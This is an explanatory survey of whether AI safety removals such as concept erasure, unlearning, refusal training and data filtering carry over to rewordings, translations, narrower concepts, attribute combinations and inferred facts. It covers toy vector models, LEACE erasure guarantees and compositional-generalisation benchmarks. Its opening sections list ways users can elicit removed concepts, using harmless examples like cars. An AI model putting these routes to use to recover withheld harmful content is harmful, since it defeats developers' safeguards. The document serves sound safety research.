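# Whether safety removals cover new combinations of a concept or only the forms they were trained on

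## What it means for a removal to cover a concept

Generative AI models learn from large collections of text and images, including content that developers do not want them to reproduce, such as weapons instructions, private details about real people, copyrighted characters, and nudity. Developers either remove this content from the data before training or change the model afterward. A removal is any change, to the data or the model, meant to stop the model from producing some content, and a concept is the content that the removal targets.

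Every removal is based on a limited set of examples, such as a handful of prompts, several hundred questions or a set of labelled documents. Users can ask for the same thing in words, languages and combinations that the developer never tried, and whether the removal still works on those requests has to be tested.

As a harmless example, suppose a developer wants a model to stop depicting or discussing cars, and trains it on requests like "a photo of a car" until it no longer complies. There are still at least five other ways to elicit the concept.

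The easiest change is to reword the request. A user can write "automobile" instead of "car", describe a metal cabin on four wheels, or ask for "un coche" in Spanish. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024), a set of tests for image models, includes prompts translated into Spanish and four other European languages. For language models, *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested 174 pairings of language and script.

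A user can also leave out the target's name and ask for one of its descendants, meaning a narrower concept, such as "hatchback" when the target is "car". *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image model that still drew a mammal for "a poodle running in the park" after "mammal" had been erased.

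A third route is to add attributes. "A small red wooden car" is still a car, though the examples used for the removal may include nothing like it. A fourth is to ask for the car together with something else, as in Dai and colleagues' prompt "a yellow car and a green tree". The car may still appear, or it may disappear and the tree may take on its yellow color. A joint request can also put several erased concepts into one scene. Ko, Kim and Lee (2026) write in *Mosaic* that earlier benchmarks missed this case because those benchmarks tested each concept on separate images.

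The last route is inference, which matters mostly for language models. If a model no longer answers who built the first car but still holds the facts that Carl Benz built the Patent-Motorwagen and that it was the first car, a user can work out the answer from those facts. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give an example from the Harry Potter novels, where a model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still retain that both are children of Arthur and Molly. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the term "deep unlearning" for a removal after which the target fact no longer follows from what the model retains, and "superficial unlearning" for one that blocks only the fact itself.

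Nothing stops a user from mixing routes. A Spanish request for a red taxi next to a tree uses four of them at once.

### Four kinds of removal

Concept erasure applies to image models. Most of these are diffusion models, which start from random noise and clean it up step by step while an encoded version of the prompt steers each step. Erasure edits either the network or the signals that steer it. To erase "car", for example, a widely used method called ESD trains the model further so that its output for that word moves toward its output for no prompt at all, and the word stops steering the picture. Other methods subtract a "car" direction from the encoded prompt each time the model is used. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a method that needs only four images per concept. The erasure succeeds if cars disappear from the pictures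 and everything else stays the same.

Unlearning starts with a forget set of examples the model should lose and a retain set of examples it should keep. Under the usual definition, given by Skow and colleagues, the model should behave after further training or editing as if it had learned from all its data except the forget set. Their measure of residual access is 0 when the unlearned model matches a model actually trained without the forget set, and 1 when unlearning has changed nothing.

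The definition leaves open what the forget set stands for. Suppose the training data contain 100,000 photographs of cars and the forget set holds 1,000 of them. A model trained on the other 99,000 would still draw cars well, so an unlearned model that also does so meets the definition. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes calling this literal goal "untraining" and reserving "unlearning" for a more ambitious one, in which the forget set is a sample of some wider concept and the model should end up like one never trained on any instance of it. As *Unmerge* (2026) points out, the two goals coincide when the forget set contains every training instance of the concept. If the model can still draw a car that was absent from the forget set, that counts as a failure only under the ambitious goal.

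Even thoroughly deleting a concept from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model won't produce it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who deletes all copyrighted images of Spiderman and retrains from scratch. The new model might still produce something very like Spiderman by generalizing from the remaining data.

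Refusal training changes a model's responses but leaves its knowledge in place. The developer collects requests that the model should decline, pairs them with refusals and trains on the pairs, usually mixing in ordinary answers so that the model does not refuse everything. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, did this for harmless concepts such as "rivers". For each concept, they took 20 questions about it and 20 about its descendants, generated eight refusals per question, and added normal answers to questions from outside the concept's branch, for 1,920 training examples in all. A successful model declines questions about rivers, including specific ones such as the Nile, but still answers questions about oceans.

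In data filtering, a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text) marks material about the concept, and the developer removes it before training the main model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried this with medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They wanted a model that was bad at medicine but normal at everything else, including biology, and they got medical exam scores close to random guessing with no noticeable loss on other subjects. Filtering removes only what the classifier recognises, so if it misses a discussion of cars in some little-used language, that discussion stays in the training data. Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) finds it durable against unwanted scientific knowledge but much less so against toxic language or compliance with harmful requests.

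### Coverage and spillover on a grid

Researchers often study how models learn combinations by laying them out on a grid. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) take two properties with *n* values each, train a model on *k* cells in every row and column, and test it on the remaining cells. Every value appears in training, so a failure on those cells cannot come from an unfamiliar value. The same layout works for removals. In the grid below, *n* is 4 and *k* is 2.

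| | red | blue | small | wooden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **car** (remove) | trained | held out | trained | held out |
| **bus** (keep) | trained | held out | held out | trained |
| **chair** (keep) | held out | trained | trained | held out |
| **bird** (keep) | held out | trained | held out | trained |

The developer has trained the model to lose red cars and small cars, and to keep red buses, blue chairs and so on. "Blue car" is a held-out combination because the removal's examples included cars and blue things, but no blue cars.

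Coverage is the share of the concept's forms and combinations on which the removal works, which in this grid means the share of the top row. In an invented example, a tester requests 100 images for each cell in that row. Cars appear in none of the images for the trained cells, "red car" and "small car". In the held-out cells, they appear in 20 images for "blue car" and 80 for "wooden car". The removal has therefore worked on all 200 images from the trained cells (100%) and on 100 of the 200 from the held-out cells (50%). Coverage of the whole row is 75%.

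The coverage a tester reports depends heavily on where the prompts come from. Someone who draws nine prompts in ten from the trained cells would report 95% for this same model. Real concepts also have far more cells. The SEE benchmark in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) combines three sizes, three colours and three materials, each optional, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts for every object. If a removal is trained on only the bare word "car", and works every time on that prompt and half the time on the other 63, its coverage is (1 + 31.5) / 64, or about 51%, barely above the 50% it scores on the untrained prompts.

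Spillover is the share of harmless content lost, measured here across the lower three rows, which hold 1,200 images at 100 per cell. If the original model drew the right object in 1,150 of them and the edited model does so in 920, spillover is 230 out of 1,150, or 20%. We compare against the original model because image models make mistakes even without editing; the unedited model in Saha and colleagues' main tests drew the requested concept about 92% of the time. Neither coverage nor spillover means much without the other, since a model that produces a grey square for every prompt has complete coverage of "car" but also 100% spillover.

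Papers use different names for measures of coverage and spillover. Saha and colleagues report "target accuracy", where a low number means good coverage, and "preserve accuracy", where a high number means little spillover. Vasisht and colleagues use "generalization" for when the model's refusals extend to a concept's descendants and "specificity" for when it still answers questions about siblings and ancestors.

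The grid can be extended to cover most of the five routes. Descendants of "car" become rows beneath it, each language becomes another sheet, and a joint request involves two cells, one that the model should lose and one that it should keep. Inference is harder to fit, because a user can recover a removed fact by asking only about things that the developer meant the model to keep.

Someone also has to decide where the concept ends, which is often harder than counting its combinations. A small wooden car is probably a toy, but it is unclear whether the removal should cover it. Bogen and colleagues raise the same difficulty with people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween, and Dai and colleagues with the word "bat", which is a mammal on its own and sports equipment in "baseball bat". *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) argues that the retain set in effect defines what the model should forget.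 On that view, a benchmark has to mark the boundary finely to distinguish a successful removal from collateral damage.

### Forbidden concepts and forbidden combinations

Emptying the whole car row is the right aim only if the developer objects to cars as such. Sometimes the developer objects only to a combination whose parts are all acceptable. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, use the example of children drinking wine. An image model should be able to draw children and wine separately. They define the task as making the model much less likely to draw a theme, here underage drinking, while it draws other themes about as well as before.

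A forbidden combination is a single cell on the grid. Say the developer objects only to red cars, perhaps because they resemble a racing team's protected design. The model should then still be able to generate blue cars and red buses. If training on "red car" also blocks "blue car", that is coverage if the developer wants to remove all cars, but spillover if the developer wants to remove only red ones. The images are identical in both cases, so a test result is hard to interpret until the developer has specified the target.

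Coverage still matters when the forbidden concept is a combination, because the same theme can take many forms. For example, "boys drink beer" is one form of underage drinking. Nie and colleagues built a dataset of ten inappropriate themes with 100 combinations for each. Vasisht and colleagues set a similar task for language models. A model trained to decline questions about water bodies in England should also decline questions about rivers in London, but it should answer questions about water bodies in Africa and about England in general.

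The two targets can conflict. Nie and colleagues observe that a model that has unlearned "Superman" may still produce a lookalike from "male", "blue tights" and "red cape". The developer has forbidden the concept outright, but the user rebuilds it from permitted parts. Forbidding the parts as well would be a poor remedy. Bogen and colleagues consider what that would require for Spiderman, where the list might include comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form.

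### Rival answers

One view is that removals act on the concept itself. If "car", "coche" and a photograph of a car all lead to the same internal representation, then damaging that representation should affect all three, and held-out cells should score about as well as trained ones. *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026) reports that erasing tigers in sketches also removed them from photographs, clipart and paintings, though it damaged visually similar classes as well. For language models, *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) finds evidence that languages share a concept space, and reports that unlearning transfers more between languages that are more strongly linked through that space.

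The opposing view is that removals act only on the forms in their training examples. If so, held-out scores should fall as requests look less like those examples, even when the meaning stays the same. Skow and colleagues had models unlearn facts using Hindi questions written in Latin letters, and found that the facts were still largely accessible when the same questions were written in Hindi's own script. They conclude that the methods they tested "suppress syntactic routes rather than semantic pathways".

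A third position is that a removal's reach depends on the method, the data and how the model represents the concept. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), the same method removed facts from every tested language when the training examples were in English or Japanese, but left a good part of them accessible when the examples were in Arabic. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) suggests that methods may differ because some only steer an image model away from a concept, while others destroy its ability to draw it. Variety in the examples may matter too. When Uselis and colleagues trained image classifiers, a wider variety of combinations improved performance on unseen ones, but more images of the same combinations did not. If removal resembles learning in this respect, a developer removing the concept of cars would do better to add a few blue and wooden cars to the examples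 than another thousand red ones.

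## Theory: when removing a part removes every combination

Whether a removal trained on plain cars also stops red ones depends on how the model represents a red car. A neural network turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers that its later layers work with. In a simple model of these vectors, an object with an attribute is the sum of three terms:

vector for "red car" = car part + red part + interaction

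The car part is the same for every car and the red part is the same for every red thing. The interaction is whatever those two parts don't explain. For example, it might reflect that many red cars in the training data are sports cars.

Some erasure methods work by projection, which deletes every vector's component along a chosen direction. If a developer deletes the direction of the car part and all interactions are zero, then red cars, small cars and wooden cars lose everything that made them cars. The removal covers every combination, including those the developer never thought of, and a single example would have been enough to find the direction.

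Removing a part may not remove every combination if the parts interact. In a toy model, each vector has three coordinates, one each for the car part, the attribute part and their interaction. The model draws a car whenever the first and third coordinates sum to more than 2. If the developer deletes the first coordinate by setting it to zero, the model still draws a car whenever the third is more than 2.

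| Prompt | Vector | Sum before removal | Sum after removal | Still draws a car? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | no |
| small car | (4, 2, 1) | 5 | 1 | no |
| red car | (4, 2, 3) | 7 | 3 | yes |

After the removal, only the interaction counts toward the sum. For the removal to work, the interaction must stay at or below the threshold, but it need not be zero. A developer who tested "car" and "small car" would see the removal succeed both times and have no reason to suspect that "red car" still works.

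Deleting the third coordinate as well would stop all three prompts, but the developer needs an example of a red car to discover that this coordinate matters. If wooden cars have their own interaction in a fourth coordinate, the developer needs an example of a wooden car too. With 50 objects and 40 attributes, there are 90 parts but 2,000 possible interactions. Each extra deletion also risks spillover, because red buses may depend on the same coordinate as red cars.

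### When interactions vanish, and where they come from

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, worked out when a model's vectors must be free of interactions between properties. They consider properties with two values each, such as red or not red, and train a linear reader for each property, meaning a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates. The readers are trained on only some of the combinations, but they must classify every combination correctly and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on. Uselis and colleagues prove that, under standard training, this is possible only if each vector is a sum of one part per property, with no interaction, and changes in different properties point in perpendicular directions. The converse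 also holds. With ten properties, training on 11 well-chosen combinations is enough to classify all 1,024.

Because the parts of a concept add together, deleting the direction that separates cars from non-cars makes the two identical in every combination. The deletion leaves the difference between red and not red intact because the color direction is perpendicular to the car direction. But the theorem does not require two values of the same property, such as "car" and "bus", to be perpendicular. If the bus part lies partly along the car part, the removal also damages buses.

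This suggests that parts are easiest to remove from models that combine them well. But the theorem is about classifiers that take an image model's vectors as input, and generating an image from a prompt is a different task.

Interactions can also arise from training itself. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied kernel models, which keep a fixed internal representation and learn only a weighted sum on top of it. These models approximate very wide neural networks and, under some conditions, the fine-tuning of existing ones. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For inputs with two components, they prove that the output takes one of two forms:

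- on a pair that was in the training data, *f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₁₂
- on a new pair, *f*₁ + *f*₂

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are values the model has learned for the individual components, and *f*₁₂ is a value for the exact pair. The pair term lets the model fit any training data, but it contributes nothing on a new pair.

Lippl and Stachenfeld did not study removals, but a model also learns a removal made by further training, so part of it could end up in pair terms. If fine-tuning on "red car" stores some of the change under that pair, that part won't carry over to "blue car".

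They call this problem a "memorization leak" and calculate its size for a simple task. Each component has a hidden number, and the model has to output the sum of two of them. On new pairs its answers are too small by a factor of

*m* = *pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*)

where *S* is the weight that the representation gives to each single component and *p* is the number of values that the training data pair with every other value. If *S* is 0.4 for each component, the exact pair gets the remaining 0.2. With *p* = 1, *m* is then 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, and with *p* = 3 it rises to 0.86. The leak disappears when *S* is 0.5, because the representation then gives no weight to pairs. If a removal followed the same formula in the first case, one that lowered the model's score for drawing a car by 6 on trained combinations would lower it by only 4 on a new one. That might not be enough to stop the car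 from appearing.

### What linear erasure guarantees

So far the developer has known which direction to delete. In practice it has to be estimated from examples, and the best-understood way to do so is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, start with a set of vectors labelled by whether the concept is present. They prove that the following conditions are equivalent:

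- No linear predictor (a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant) can predict the label better than a constant guess, under any convex loss.
- The average vector is the same with and without the concept.
- The label has zero covariance with every coordinate.

A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. It is convex if the penalty for the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error and cross-entropy are both convex.

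If the car vectors and the vectors without cars have the same average, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. Because the penalty is convex, a predictor's average penalty over the car vectors is at least the penalty for its average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction equals its prediction for the average car vector. The same reasoning applies to the vectors without cars. When the two average vectors are equal, the average prediction is the same for both groups, and guessing that value every time does at least as well as the predictor.

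LEACE therefore only has to cancel the covariance. It rescales the space so that the data vary equally in all directions, projects out the directions in which the label and the vectors vary together, and reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, this deletes at most one direction. Of all the linear edits that meet the conditions, LEACE changes the vectors least in mean squared distance. Belrose and colleagues tested it on vectors that the language model BERT produced from short biographies. After they erased gender, linear classifiers could predict it no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

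The guarantee holds for the data used to fit the eraser. On new examples of the same kind, there is some estimation error. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this error grows with the length of the vectors and shrinks as the number of examples increases, so a developer can reduce it by collecting more data.

More data of the same kind doesn't make a removal cover new combinations. Suppose the developer of the toy model fits LEACE to plain cars and empty scenes, which differ only in the first coordinate. LEACE makes that coordinate equal for both. A red car still has a 3 in the third coordinate, where a linear predictor can find it, and adding more plain cars would not change this.

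Even adding red cars to the data may not be enough. Suppose the developer uses equal numbers of four kinds of image:

| | plain | red |
|---|---|---|
| **car** | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 3) |
| **no car** | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |

The average car image is (4, 1, 1.5) and the average image without a car is (0, 1, 0), so LEACE deletes the direction of their difference, (4, 0, 1.5). But the difference is (4, 0, 3) among red images and (4, 0, 0) among plain ones. Neither lies along the deleted direction, so part of each remains. These remaining parts are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the overall average. LEACE's guarantee holds, but anyone who knows that an image is red can still tell from its vector whether it contains a car.

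He and colleagues prove this more generally. If the concept's signal points in different directions in two groups, LEACE leaves some of it in at least one group, even when the concept and the grouping are statistically independent. They propose a variant that deletes the signal within each group, but fitting it requires examples labelled with both the concept and the group. To cover many attributes this way, a developer would need labelled examples for all of them, and so would have to list the combinations in advance.

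### Nonlinear readers

The theorem also does not cover nonlinear predictors. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. If the clusters are the same size and equally far from the centre, and the concept is present in the upper right and lower left but absent in the other two, then the points with the concept and the points without it both average to the centre. No linear predictor therefore beats a constant guess, but a classifier that identifies a point's quadrant can predict the concept perfectly.

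Such a classifier is barely nonlinear, since it computes four weighted sums and picks the largest. Language models choose among possible next words in much the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that earlier work wrongly assumed a final layer of this kind could not recover an erased concept. But they prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, a classifier with only two classes can't leak the concept.

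Erasing a concept so that no classifier can recover it is much harder, and even testing for this is difficult. In one experiment in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), neural-network classifiers did no better than chance on the erased vectors, while a support vector machine, another type of classifier, was still about 80% accurate. The neural networks did about as well after the researchers processed the vectors further, so the information had survived the erasure and the networks had at first failed to learn to detect it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes an eraser with a proof of complete nonlinear removal, but the proof relies on conditions that must hold across the whole population of data.

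Perfect erasure across a population can leave a concept readable within a group. He and colleagues illustrate this with two independent fair coin flips. One flip decides whether an image contains a car, the other decides whether it is red, and the erased vector records only whether the two flips match. No reader of any kind can use that vector alone to predict better than chance whether an image contains a car. Among red images, however, a reader can identify every car, because the flips match only when the image contains one.

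### Forbidding a combination of allowed parts

Deleting a part is the wrong approach when the parts are allowed and only their combination is forbidden, as with children drinking wine. The developer needs a safeguard that judges the whole request. A simple version gives each part a score, adds the scores and blocks the request if the total exceeds a threshold. This works for a single forbidden pair. With 2 points each for "child" and "wine", none for "adult" and "juice", and a threshold of 3, the safeguard blocks only requests that combine a child with wine.

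It cannot work for some sets of two forbidden pairs. Suppose red cars and blue buses are protected designs, while blue cars and red buses are fine. Let *t* be the threshold. To block the two protected designs, the scores must satisfy

car + red > *t* and bus + blue > *t*

so the four scores together come to more than 2*t*. To allow the other two combinations, they must satisfy

car + blue ≤ *t* and bus + red ≤ *t*

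so the same four scores together come to at most 2*t*. Both cannot be true. The argument applies to any objects A1 and A2 and attributes B1 and B2: no additive score with one threshold can forbid (A1, B2) and (A2, B1) while allowing (A1, B1) and (A2, B2). More training data cannot help, since no suitable scores exist.

The proof does not apply to a safeguard with two thresholds. If "bus" and "red" score 2 points each and "car" and "blue" score 0, then blue cars total 0, red cars and blue buses total 2, and red buses total 4. Blocking totals between 1 and 3 therefore blocks only red cars and blue buses, as intended. But the effect of color now depends on the vehicle, because changing blue to red moves a car into the blocked range and a bus out of it. The safeguard therefore represents an interaction between the parts, as it would if "red car" and "blue bus" had their own scores.

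Additive scores have another weakness in scenes with several people or objects. "A child drinking wine beside an adult drinking juice" and "a child drinking juice beside an adult drinking wine" contain the same parts, so they get the same total, even though only the first shows underage drinking. To distinguish them, a safeguard has to represent who is drinking what.

In Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models, a request with three components gets a value for each component and for each pair that appeared together in training. If a safeguard has learned to block a child with wine at a dinner table, the value for "child" and "wine" also applies at a beach. But if training never paired "child" with "beer", that pair has no value, and the model has only the values for single components and any other pairs from training. To carry the block over from wine to beer, it would need a representation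 in which the two share a component, such as "alcohol". On this theory, a developer should include many different forbidden pairs in training but does not need to repeat each one in every setting.

### A certificate from the parts alone

Ideally, a developer could test the parts and get a guarantee for all their combinations. *When Does Composition Compose?* (Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Shastry) proposes such a guarantee for models that learn to combine concepts. It follows the PAC ("probably approximately correct") tradition in learning theory, which bounds a model's error, with a stated probability, from a finite number of examples.

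The framework assumes that the right answer for a combination follows by some rule from its parts, and that the model has an internal operation for combining parts. "Compositional faithfulness" is the degree to which that operation matches the true rule. For faithful models, Karuturi and colleagues derive an error bound with terms for the quality of the representation, its reliability, and the statistical error from a limited sample. They also derive a "safety radius" that can be computed from data on the parts, without observing any new combinations. They use the framework to predict before deployment whether a model will fail on unfamiliar combinations, and apply it to two open language models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

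None of their results is about removals. The certificate concerns whether a model combines parts correctly, and a model that did so perfectly would draw red cars whenever asked. To apply the certificate to a removal, someone would have to define the task as "no cars in any combination" and show that the edited model was faithful to that definition.

Data on the parts alone could not establish this. Two versions of the toy model could have identical vectors for "car" and "red" but different interactions for "red car", 3 in one and 0 in the other. Every test of the separate parts would give the same result for both, but deleting the first coordinate would stop red cars only in the version where the interaction is 0. Any certificate based on parts must therefore assume some limit on interactions, and here that limit would have to come from faithfulness.

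Ordinary models may not meet such an assumption. In *The Spurious Composition Problem*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues study how much a model's representation of one part reveals about the parts that appeared with it in training. If most cars in the data were red, the representation of "car" might contain a trace of red. They prove that a model can handle new combinations perfectly only if this leakage is zero, and that standard training produces some leakage on any realistic dataset. If the leakage is small, the loss of performance on new combinations is at most proportional to the square root of the leakage, so cutting leakage a hundredfold tightens the bound only tenfold.

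### From theorems to real networks

The size of the interactions in a real network has to be measured. Uselis and colleagues found that sums of separate parts explained only about 40% to 60% of the variation in the vectors of several widely used image encoders. A developer can't predict from that figure alone how many combinations a removal will cover, because an interaction's effect also depends on its coordinate. In the toy model, an interaction of 3 makes the removal fail if it falls in the third coordinate but has no effect in the second, which the model ignores when deciding whether to draw a car.

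The theorems also take the list of parts as given. A researcher may count "toy car" as a car with an attribute, while the model represents it as a kind of toy. Whether "coche" and "car" share a part also depends on the particular model, as does whether a user can work out a removed fact from the facts that remain.

It is also unclear how closely large models follow the kernel theory. Lippl and Stachenfeld found the patterns it predicts in several image networks, but they gave no quantitative bounds for deep networks and left large language models to future work.

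Finally, generative models process their vectors through many nonlinear layers, so a guarantee about linear predictors at one layer is not enough to predict what the model will produce. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of several language models to erase information about parts of speech. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, this raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69, so linear erasure can clearly change what a whole network does. But parts of speech are a very broad target, and Belrose and colleagues called for experiments on much narrower concepts that directly check the model's behaviour.

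## Experiments on how models learn combinations

Theory does not settle how far real networks generalize to new combinations of what they have learned. Researchers have tested this by training models on some combinations of familiar parts and testing them on others. Most train small models from scratch on artificial data so that they know which combinations each model has already seen. None of these experiments involves removing anything from a model. But when a removal is made by training, the model also learns it from examples, so it matters which kinds of examples lead models to generalize to new combinations.

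### Familiar words in new places

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a model has to translate into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which were then the standard design for language tasks, on a random 80% of the commands. The best network got 99.8% of the remaining commands right.

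In a harder test, the training data included "jump" only as a one-word command, alongside all the combinations of other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". The best network scored 1.2% on new combinations with "jump", such as "jump twice". When Lake and Baroni repeated the test with "turn left" in place of "jump", the best score was 90.3%. They suggest that this is because the network had seen how the action LTURN fits into longer sequences, since other commands such as "walk left" also produce it, but had seen JUMP only in response to the one-word command.

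A person who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean wouldn't need examples of "jump" in combinations, but the network improved gradually as its training data included more of them. With 8 of these combinations, it got 38.3% of the others right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%.

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used sentences closer to ordinary English. The model reads a sentence and writes its meaning in a logical notation, so "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

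`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, and the last two terms mean that the hedgehog did the eating and the cake was eaten. In the training data, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject. The test includes sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object. COGS has 21 kinds of held-out case, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Kim and Linzen trained recurrent networks and Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Average accuracy was 96% to 99% on sentences like those in training but only 16% to 35% on the held-out cases. The models had more trouble with phrases in new positions than with single words in new positions. For example, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appeared in training only as objects, and the models had to interpret them as subjects in the test.

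CFQ, from Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, contains 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The model turns each question into a database query. "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 stands for a person's name, becomes

`select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`

Three types of network scored 97% to 99% when the questions were split randomly into training and test sets, but 15% to 19% on splits designed to make the combinations in the test questions as unfamiliar as possible.

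All these scores are now out of date. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) reports that specialised methods reach near-perfect accuracy on SCAN and COGS, although many need extra training data or drastic changes to the network's design. One specialised system, described in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), scored 99.6% on SCAN after training on randomly generated grammars instead of SCAN's own examples. In the same comparison, ordinary Transformers trained on SCAN still failed on longer commands and new templates.

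### Measuring how new the combinations are

Keysers and colleagues built CFQ's difficult splits by measuring how much the test questions differ from the training questions. They call the basic building blocks of the questions atoms and the structures built from them compounds. Atom divergence measures how much the mix of atoms differs between training and test data, and compound divergence does the same for compounds. Both range from 0, for identical mixes, to 1, for no overlap. A good test of compositional generalization has low atom divergence and high compound divergence, so the parts are familiar but their combinations are not.

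Both measures use the formula

*D* = 1 − Σ *p*^α *q*^(1−α)

where *p* is an item's share of the training data, *q* is its share of the test data, and the sum runs over all items. For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats the two shares alike. For compounds it is 0.1, so what matters most is whether a test compound appears in training at all, and its exact frequency matters much less.

For example, suppose each item is a color paired with an object, and that pair is the only compound. All pairs listed in a cell are equally common.

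| Training data | Test data | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| red car, blue bus, blue car, red bus | the same four pairs | 0 | 0 |
| red car, blue bus | all four pairs | 0 | 0.46 |
| red car, blue bus | blue car, red bus | 0 | 1 |

CFQ's hardest splits have a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of at most 0.02. Keysers and colleagues also made splits with intermediate compound divergence and found that accuracy fell steadily as it rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11% to 22%. They found the same pattern in new splits of SCAN.

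### Variety in the training data

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) disputes the idea that Transformers are bad at moving phrases to new positions. Moisio and colleagues argue that COGS has too little "type diversity", which is the number of ways to build a phrase of a given type. Its training data contain hundreds of nouns but only three ways to build a noun phrase: a name, a simple noun like "a cat", and a noun with a preposition, like "a cat on a mat".

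They tested this on the COGS case in which phrases like "a cat on a mat" appear only as objects in training but as subjects in the test. They added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data in steps, but never the held-out combination, and trained 12 Transformers from different random starting points at each step.

| Training data (each row keeps the additions above it) | Average accuracy on the held-out case |
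|---|---|
| COGS, enlarged with more sentences of the same kinds | 1.7% |
| phrases like "a dog eating a bone", as subjects only | 6.2% |
| the same phrases as objects too | 16.8% |
| adjectives | 26.0% |
| relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| plurals | 69.3% |
| more verb tenses | 73.3% |
| two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The first row controls for the amount of data. It has about 60% more sentences than the original COGS, made by swapping words in existing ones, and the extra sentences did not help at all. The verb tenses are another check, since they add variety but no new kinds of noun phrase. The gain from them was well within the variation between runs.

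Moisio and colleagues built 120 versions of the SCAN training data and trained 14 models of about one million parameters on each. The versions differed in how many verbs, verb phrases and whole-command structures they contained, and the models had to use a held-out example of each in new combinations. Accuracy rose from around 0% to 3% to roughly 60% to 90% as the relevant kind of variety increased. New structures were no harder than new words when the training data had similar variety in both.

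Other kinds of variety sometimes reduced accuracy. With 90 extra verbs in the training data, the models used "jump" correctly in new combinations 93% of the time, but adding 90 kinds of verb phrase as well cut this to 76%. The datasets were nearly the same size, so those with more structures had fewer examples of each.

These results also undermine compound divergence as a general measure of difficulty. Higher compound divergence went with lower accuracy in Keysers and colleagues' experiments but with higher accuracy in the SCAN variants, where the average correlations were 0.94 for new verbs, 0.96 for new verb phrases and 0.89 for new command structures. High divergence can therefore reflect either a harder test or a richer training set. For example, adding green cars and green buses to the training data in the second row of the table of cars and buses should help the model, because it shows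 that the same color can go with either object. But it also raises compound divergence from 0.46 to 0.50 and atom divergence from 0 to 0.15, even though the test is unchanged.

Moisio and colleagues used small models and one training configuration per experiment. Results often varied widely between runs, and accuracy tended to level off below 100%. Part of the original difficulty of COGS also came from its output format. *ReCOGS* (2023) had already shown that incidental details of the notation strongly affect scores.

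### Language models with unknown training data

Large language models learn from so much text that researchers rarely know which combinations a model has not seen. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this problem "combination leakage". A model may do well on a supposedly held-out combination because it saw that combination during its original training. *COGITAO* (2025), a framework for testing visual reasoning, raises the same problem for frontier models. High scores on benchmarks such as SCAN or COGS would therefore be weak evidence of how well today's models handle new combinations.

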